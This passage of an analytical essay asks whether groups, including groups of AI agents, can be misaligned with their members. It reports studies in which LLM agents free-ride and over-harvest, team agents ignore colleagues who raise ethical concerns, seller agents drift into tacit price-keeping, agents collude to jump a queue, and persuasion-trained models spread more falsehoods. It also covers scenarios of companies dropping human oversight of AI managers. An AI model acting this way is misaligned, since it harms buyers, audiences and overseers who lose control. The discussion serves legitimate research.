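4. A system is misaligned with people when it persistently fails their goals although a result that all of them would prefer is feasible.

It follows that some groups are misaligned with all their members. The first premise is arithmetic, and the prisoner's dilemma proves it. The next two are claims about the world, and the last is a definition. The words "all of them" are necessary because without them, a group of children that divided a cake fairly would count as misaligned with every child who wanted a bigger slice.

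People who make this argument often add that no member is at fault, but that doesn't follow from the premises. Fullhart blamed the two surgeons because each would have stayed at home even if the other had been going, and a player in a prisoner's dilemma also defects whatever the other does. Whether that is wrong depends partly on what cooperating alone would achieve. At the equilibrium with eleven herders, each keeps ten animals and earns 100. If one herder cut back to 5.5 animals and nobody else reacted, that herder would lose about 20 and the other ten would gain 450 between them, so refusing to cut back might look selfish. But the others would then do better to add animals, and once they had, the first herder would be down by about 43 and the others up by only 83 in total, which makes it harder to blame a herder for refusing.

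Some writers also conclude that the group pursues a goal alien to its members, but this assumes that the group has a goal of its own. As explained earlier, the herders have no goal as a group, though a company may.

### What "emergent" means here

Writers on AI often call this kind of failure emergent. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for collective failures that arise from interaction and that nobody could predict by studying any single agent in isolation. The delay on Braess's roads is emergent in this sense, since studying one driver alone would show only that the driver prefers short trips. But anyone who knows what all the drivers want and how the roads connect can calculate that each trip will take 80 minutes.

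"Emergent misalignment" is also the name of an unrelated effect that occurs in a single model rather than a group. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes experiments in which Jan Betley and colleagues gave language models extra training on a narrow set of unsafe examples. The models then began to behave harmfully or deceptively on other subjects too.

### Whether choices reveal what people want

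People who complain about a practice but keep taking part in it do not necessarily prefer it to the alternative. Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices, but as the first section explained, players choose only their own strategy, not the whole outcome. One of Braess's drivers can choose a drive of 80 minutes or 85, but not the 65-minute drive that everyone had before the link opened.

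To find out what people think of the joint alternative, somebody has to offer it to them, for example by letting the drivers vote on closing the link. In the social media experiment, the average TikTok user wanted to be paid to quit by themselves but would have paid for the whole campus to quit. Such answers are imperfect, since people may vote for a rule that they expect to evade, but they do concern the joint alternative.

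The objection succeeds where nobody has evidence of that kind. In a critique of Alexander's essay, the blog Nintil makes this point about sweatshop owners, who may not care much about their workers.

### Whether people would bargain their way out

If a change would benefit everyone, somebody could propose a deal. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's legal rights were clear, people would agree to stop any harm that cost its victims more than it would cost to stop. On this view, a deficient equilibrium lasts only if organising the change would cost more than the change is worth. Coase thought costless bargaining very unrealistic and wanted economists to study the costs. In 1979 Carl Dahlman went further and argued that bargaining costs are as real as any others, so an outcome isn't inefficient if nobody can improve on it after paying them.

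Nintil discusses Alexander's example of a thousand fish farms that share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but every farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month and stops one farm's waste. If every farm had a filter, each would earn $700 a month. But a filter saves its owner only $1 a month, so nobody gains by installing one alone. Nintil asks whether people who know they are in this situation couldn't solve it.

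Suppose the farmers can meet, write a pact and enforce it on everyone who signs, at no cost. If 500 farms sign, the cleaner water is worth $500 a month to every farm on the lake. Each signatory gains $200 after paying for its filter, while each of the other farms gains the full $500. So any signatory would rather have stayed out and let the other 499 go ahead.

The same is true of any pact with more than 301 members. With exactly 301, each member earns $1, and if one left, the other 300 would have no reason to carry on. So voluntary signing produces at most 301 filters. The farms then earn about $211,000 a month in total instead of $700,000, even though bargaining and enforcement cost nothing. A threat to cancel the pact unless everybody signs isn't believable, because if 999 had signed and one refused, the 999 would still earn $699 each by going ahead.

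Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson pointed out in 2000 that in a truly voluntary agreement, people first decide whether to take part in the bargaining. In their model, the results range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and the efficient result is not robust to even very small costs of taking part.

A defender of Coase can count the difficulty of getting everyone to sign as a cost of organising. But that makes it true by definition that people lose only what it would cost them to organise, and the fish farmers can still earn $489,000 a month less than they could. The defender is right, though, that a remedy can cost more than it saves, as the tax would for two herders, so finding that a group is misaligned with its members doesn't establish that anyone should intervene.

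### Whether the cause is power

Critics of the argument say that bad arrangements last because somebody usually profits from them. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) makes this case about climate change. Researchers commonly assume that governments do too little because each hopes to benefit from the others' emissions cuts. The paper finds only weak evidence for this in quantitative data, archives and interviews with officials and other elites. It attributes climate politics mainly to conflict between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose.

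In *Comment*, a reply in the same journal, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) say the case depends on two predictions. If free riding were the problem, governments would match one another's policies, and they would do nothing without a formal agreement. Neither prediction follows from the games in earlier sections. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, of which $10 falls on the country that emits it. That country gains by avoiding any tonne that costs it less than $10 to avoid, whether or not there is a treaty and whatever other countries do. The world as a whole gains if the country avoids every tonne that costs less than $100. A free-riding government would therefore cut emissions a little without a treaty and wouldn't match other governments' policies. But a government that had to compromise between coal companies and environmentalists might do the same, so we can't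 tell from this behaviour which explanation is right.

A group isn't misaligned with all its members if some of them gain from the present arrangement and would lose under every feasible alternative, however many others suffer. But if those who suffer could compensate those who gain for accepting a change, and still come out ahead, then the group is misaligned with all its members. Power and structure can also produce misalignment together. Daron Acemoglu argued in 2003 that powerful people may block changes that would make everyone richer because nobody can guarantee that they will be compensated once they have given up power. A coal owner who would accept a fair price for closing a mine may still fight the closure if a later government could stop the payments.

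### Whether a group can be aligned at all

It may seem odd to say that a group of herders on a pasture fails to do what it should, because nobody created the group to serve anyone. By contrast, a company's founders set it up for a purpose, and engineers build a chatbot to do what its users ask. We also risk calling every bad result misalignment. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns against this in the case of AI. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time might reasonably have called that aligned. If transformers later did severe harm, someone who judged only by results would have to call the same act misaligned. Großmann concludes that we should judge a system by a target fixed in advance.

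The members' own rankings of the outcomes can serve as that target. We can ask fishers before the season starts whether they would prefer that everyone fish less, and their answer doesn't depend on how the season turns out. The word "persistently" in the fourth premise also excludes a bad outcome caused by a single piece of bad luck.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, individually or collectively, and they apply the definition to economies and states as well as to AI. A group can be misaligned in this sense without having a designer or a goal. Misalignment is also a matter of degree. The world's fisheries are much more misaligned than English motorists, who lose very little time by choosing their own routes.

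Under this definition, though, the conclusion means only that some real groups are stuck in seriously deficient equilibria. Calling these groups "misaligned" adds only a comparison with AI systems. That comparison can mislead, because an AI system with the wrong goal might resist correction, whereas the fish farmers would welcome an inspector who made everyone install a filter.

### Whether societies mostly cooperate

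Nintil mainly objects that real prisoner's dilemmas are rare. Most people deal with one another repeatedly, care at least a little about one another, and can recognize when they are in such a dilemma. Even real prisoners often cooperate. Firms that might have ruined each other sometimes merge instead, as PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com did in 2000.

Much of the evidence from laboratory games and long-lasting commons supports this, although repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. Nintil also thought that countries were moving towards the better outcome in arms races, but world military spending rose every year from 2015 to 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

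The third premise is only about some interactions, so it doesn't conflict with the claim that most of them go well. A society can cooperate in nearly everything its members do and still fail badly to protect the atmosphere. Nintil accepts that not every dilemma will end well. The objection does refute the idea that competition always wins.

### How writers on AI use the argument

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out because of AI although no single person or machine is the cause. In one of them, companies automate their management to keep up with their rivals. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and electricity, trade more and more with one another until they no longer need anyone outside the group. They keep expanding production and eventually use up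 or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

A robust agent-agnostic process carries on in much the same way whoever fills the roles in it. Critch gives wars and economies as examples and says that such processes can be good as well as bad. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, adds that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain these outcomes better than the particular agents do. Knowing whether an industry has a monopoly or strong unions may help more in predicting what it will do than knowing who runs the firms. The idea doesn't depend on the industry having a goal.

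A sceptic can ask how shareholders could lose if every company's AI system did what its own shareholders wanted, since the systems would presumably pay out the profits at some point. One answer is that companies may give up control in order to compete. Suppose every board reviews its AI manager's decisions once a week. A company that drops the reviews acts faster and wins business, so the other boards drop theirs. No company is then ahead of the rest, and each board knows less about what its company is doing. This has the structure of a contest, and all the boards would have preferred to keep their reviews. But much more would have to go wrong before all drinking water was lost, because boards and governments would have to keep failing to agree while the damage became obvious.

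Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned with people at present, because these systems can't run without people. People influence them deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also influence them without trying, because firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century.

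In their view, AI could weaken both kinds of influence even if no AI tries to take power. Firms that insist on human oversight would lose business to firms that don't. Workers who lost their wages would also lose their influence as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People could no longer rely on one part of society to correct another, since companies could use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion. People might stay comfortable for a while as the economy turned to purposes unrelated to them, or they might become unable to afford the land and energy they need to live.

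This forecast is compatible with Nintil's view of the present. It also explains why a good record so far might be a poor guide, if that record depends on systems needing people and AI removes the need. But needing people has never guaranteed that a system serves them. Fisheries depend on fishers and still waste most of what they could earn, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves mention genocides committed by states that relied on human labour. Not everyone would lose at first, either. The owners of AI companies might gain for a long time, and in that period the main problem would be their conflict with everyone else. The paper describes mechanisms but doesn't measure their strength.

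### Language models in social dilemmas

Researchers can now test parts of the argument on AI agents. The most direct tests put agents with separate interests into a social dilemma. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with three small commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to write strategies for three games, telling it to be selfish in half the cases and to serve the group in the other half. The model described each strategy in words and then turned it into a program. This produced 9,216 programs, which could play one another in large groups with little computing power.

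Each game lasted 20 rounds, and players learned only how many others had cooperated in the round before. In the public goods game, the experimenters doubled the contributions and shared them equally. In the collective risk game, everybody received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the third game, players drew on a shared resource, which grew back more slowly the more they took.

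The researchers then simulated 512 people who each used one of the models with one of the two instructions. After playing four games, each person looked at another person chosen at random and might copy that person's choice of model and instruction. The chance of copying was 50 per cent if the two had done equally well, and rose towards 73 per cent the better the other had done. These are the averages at the end of 2,000 such generations, with the group's total payoff on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible) to 100 (the highest):

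| | Payoff, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 64 | Users with the group-minded instruction, groups of 4 | Same, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 65 | 4 | 40% | 11% |
| **Collective risk** | 57 | 23 | 18% | 9% |
| **Shared resource** | 91 | 15 | 56% | 19% |

The large groups scored about the same as they would have if nobody had ever cooperated. This is true even of the score of 23 in the collective risk game. The lowest possible total in that game comes from missing the target by one contributor, so a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributed would score about 24.

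These results fit the argument well. Each program did roughly what its user had asked for, users switched to selfish instructions because selfish users earned more, and nearly everyone ended up poorer. But the multiplier was fixed at two, so a player in the public goods game got back half of each contribution in a group of 4 and about 3 per cent in a group of 64. As in the experiments on Olson's claim, this smaller return, rather than group size itself, may account for much of the difference between small and large groups. The simulated users also responded only to payoffs and couldn't talk, make rules or punish anyone. Willis and colleagues therefore present the results as a sign of risk, not a prediction.

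Results also differed between models. In the public goods game, groups made up only of Gemini's selfish programs still did well because those programs cooperated in most rounds before the last, while groups of GPT's selfish programs earned almost the lowest possible total. A developer's choices about how a model behaves may therefore affect whether its users end up with an outcome none of them wants.

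*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and let them act step by step instead of writing a program in advance. Each of the eight models played in teams of five copies of itself. The agents saw only their own rewards and couldn't talk to each other, but they kept notes from one trial to the next. Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps under the same hidden rules. The study used two games, with three sets of rules for each.

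In the first game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and agents can't pick apples while they clean. For nearly every model, fewer agents cleaned as the trials went on. Having fewer cleaners can be a sensible division of labour, and teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept both their cleaning and their earnings high. But teams of four other models, including GPT-6 Sol, cleaned less in later trials and earned less. Some agents wrote in their notes that they could leave the cleaning to the others.

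In the second game, picked apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Every team stripped the orchard bare before the end of every trial. The Claude Opus 5.5 team made its orchard last much longer than the others, and earned the most, by waiting for apples to grow back. From the third trial on, however, nearly all its agents decided that holding back wasn't worthwhile, because the others would take the apples anyway. None could rely on the others to wait, even though all five were copies of the same model and had the same reasons to do so.

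The researchers also put five different models in one team. At the river, the Claude agent kept cleaning while two others almost stopped. The team picked more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In the orchard, it gave up on holding back, writing that "Apples held back mostly go to others". One agent can keep the river clean for everybody, but it can't save the orchard by holding back if the other four are greedy. The researchers tested only three sets of rules, and agents that can communicate might do better, since people who could talk did much better in Ostrom's experiments.

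### Group failures with other causes

Several other studies report that groups of AI agents behave worse than their members, but for reasons unrelated to the incentives in a social dilemma. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents with different roles and a common goal. The 12 tasks included writing business proposals, designing a news recommender and deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In each task, the most profitable solution was in tension with ethical guidelines. For the proposals, the researchers scored ethics from 0 to 1 using the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

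With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored 0.55 higher for business value and 0.48 lower for ethics than a single agent's. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical. Single agents more often refused to take part, but that explained only about a fifth of the gap.

The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. When other agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored them and stopped emailing them. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared for the proposals and the sepsis task but stayed the same for the news recommender. The two GPT models tested showed no consistent gap.

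The agents in these teams had no conflicting interests, so none gained at the others' expense by ignoring the guidelines. The problem came from how they divided the work and passed on information. Großmann cites the study as evidence that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be aligned. That may be right, but he notes that neither this study nor the similar ones he cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

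Conformity can have a similar effect. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that a group of AI agents can get stuck on the opposite of the opinion it would normally settle on if enough of them start with that opposite opinion. Nobody rewarded the agents for either opinion, so this isn't an incentive problem.

In other experiments the incentives do cause the harm, but it falls on only some of those involved. Some of the AI sellers that Huang and colleagues studied drifted into keeping prices high without any explicit agreement, which is bad for buyers and good for sellers. In another of their tests, two agents helped each other to the front of a queue for cheap computing and left the others waiting.

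El and Zou named their study after the god in Alexander's essay, but the people harmed in it are mostly the audiences. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people read pairs of messages and chose the ones they preferred, and the models learned from the winners. Harmful content became more common in nine out of ten comparisons of the training methods that the paper highlights. The largest increase was in false information in Qwen's social media posts, which rose by 189 per cent, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. The trained model won about 57.5 per cent of contests against the untrained model, compared with the half expected if they were equally persuasive. In Llama's posts, false information fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent under the same method.

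The companies and politicians who use such models gain customers and votes, while the public suffers most of the harm. But companies and politicians could face a dilemma too. If two rival sellers both trained their models this way, each would again win about half the time, and customers might trust both less. El and Zou didn't test that, because their trained models competed against untrained ones and against each other for the approval of simulated readers, who had no memory of having been misled.
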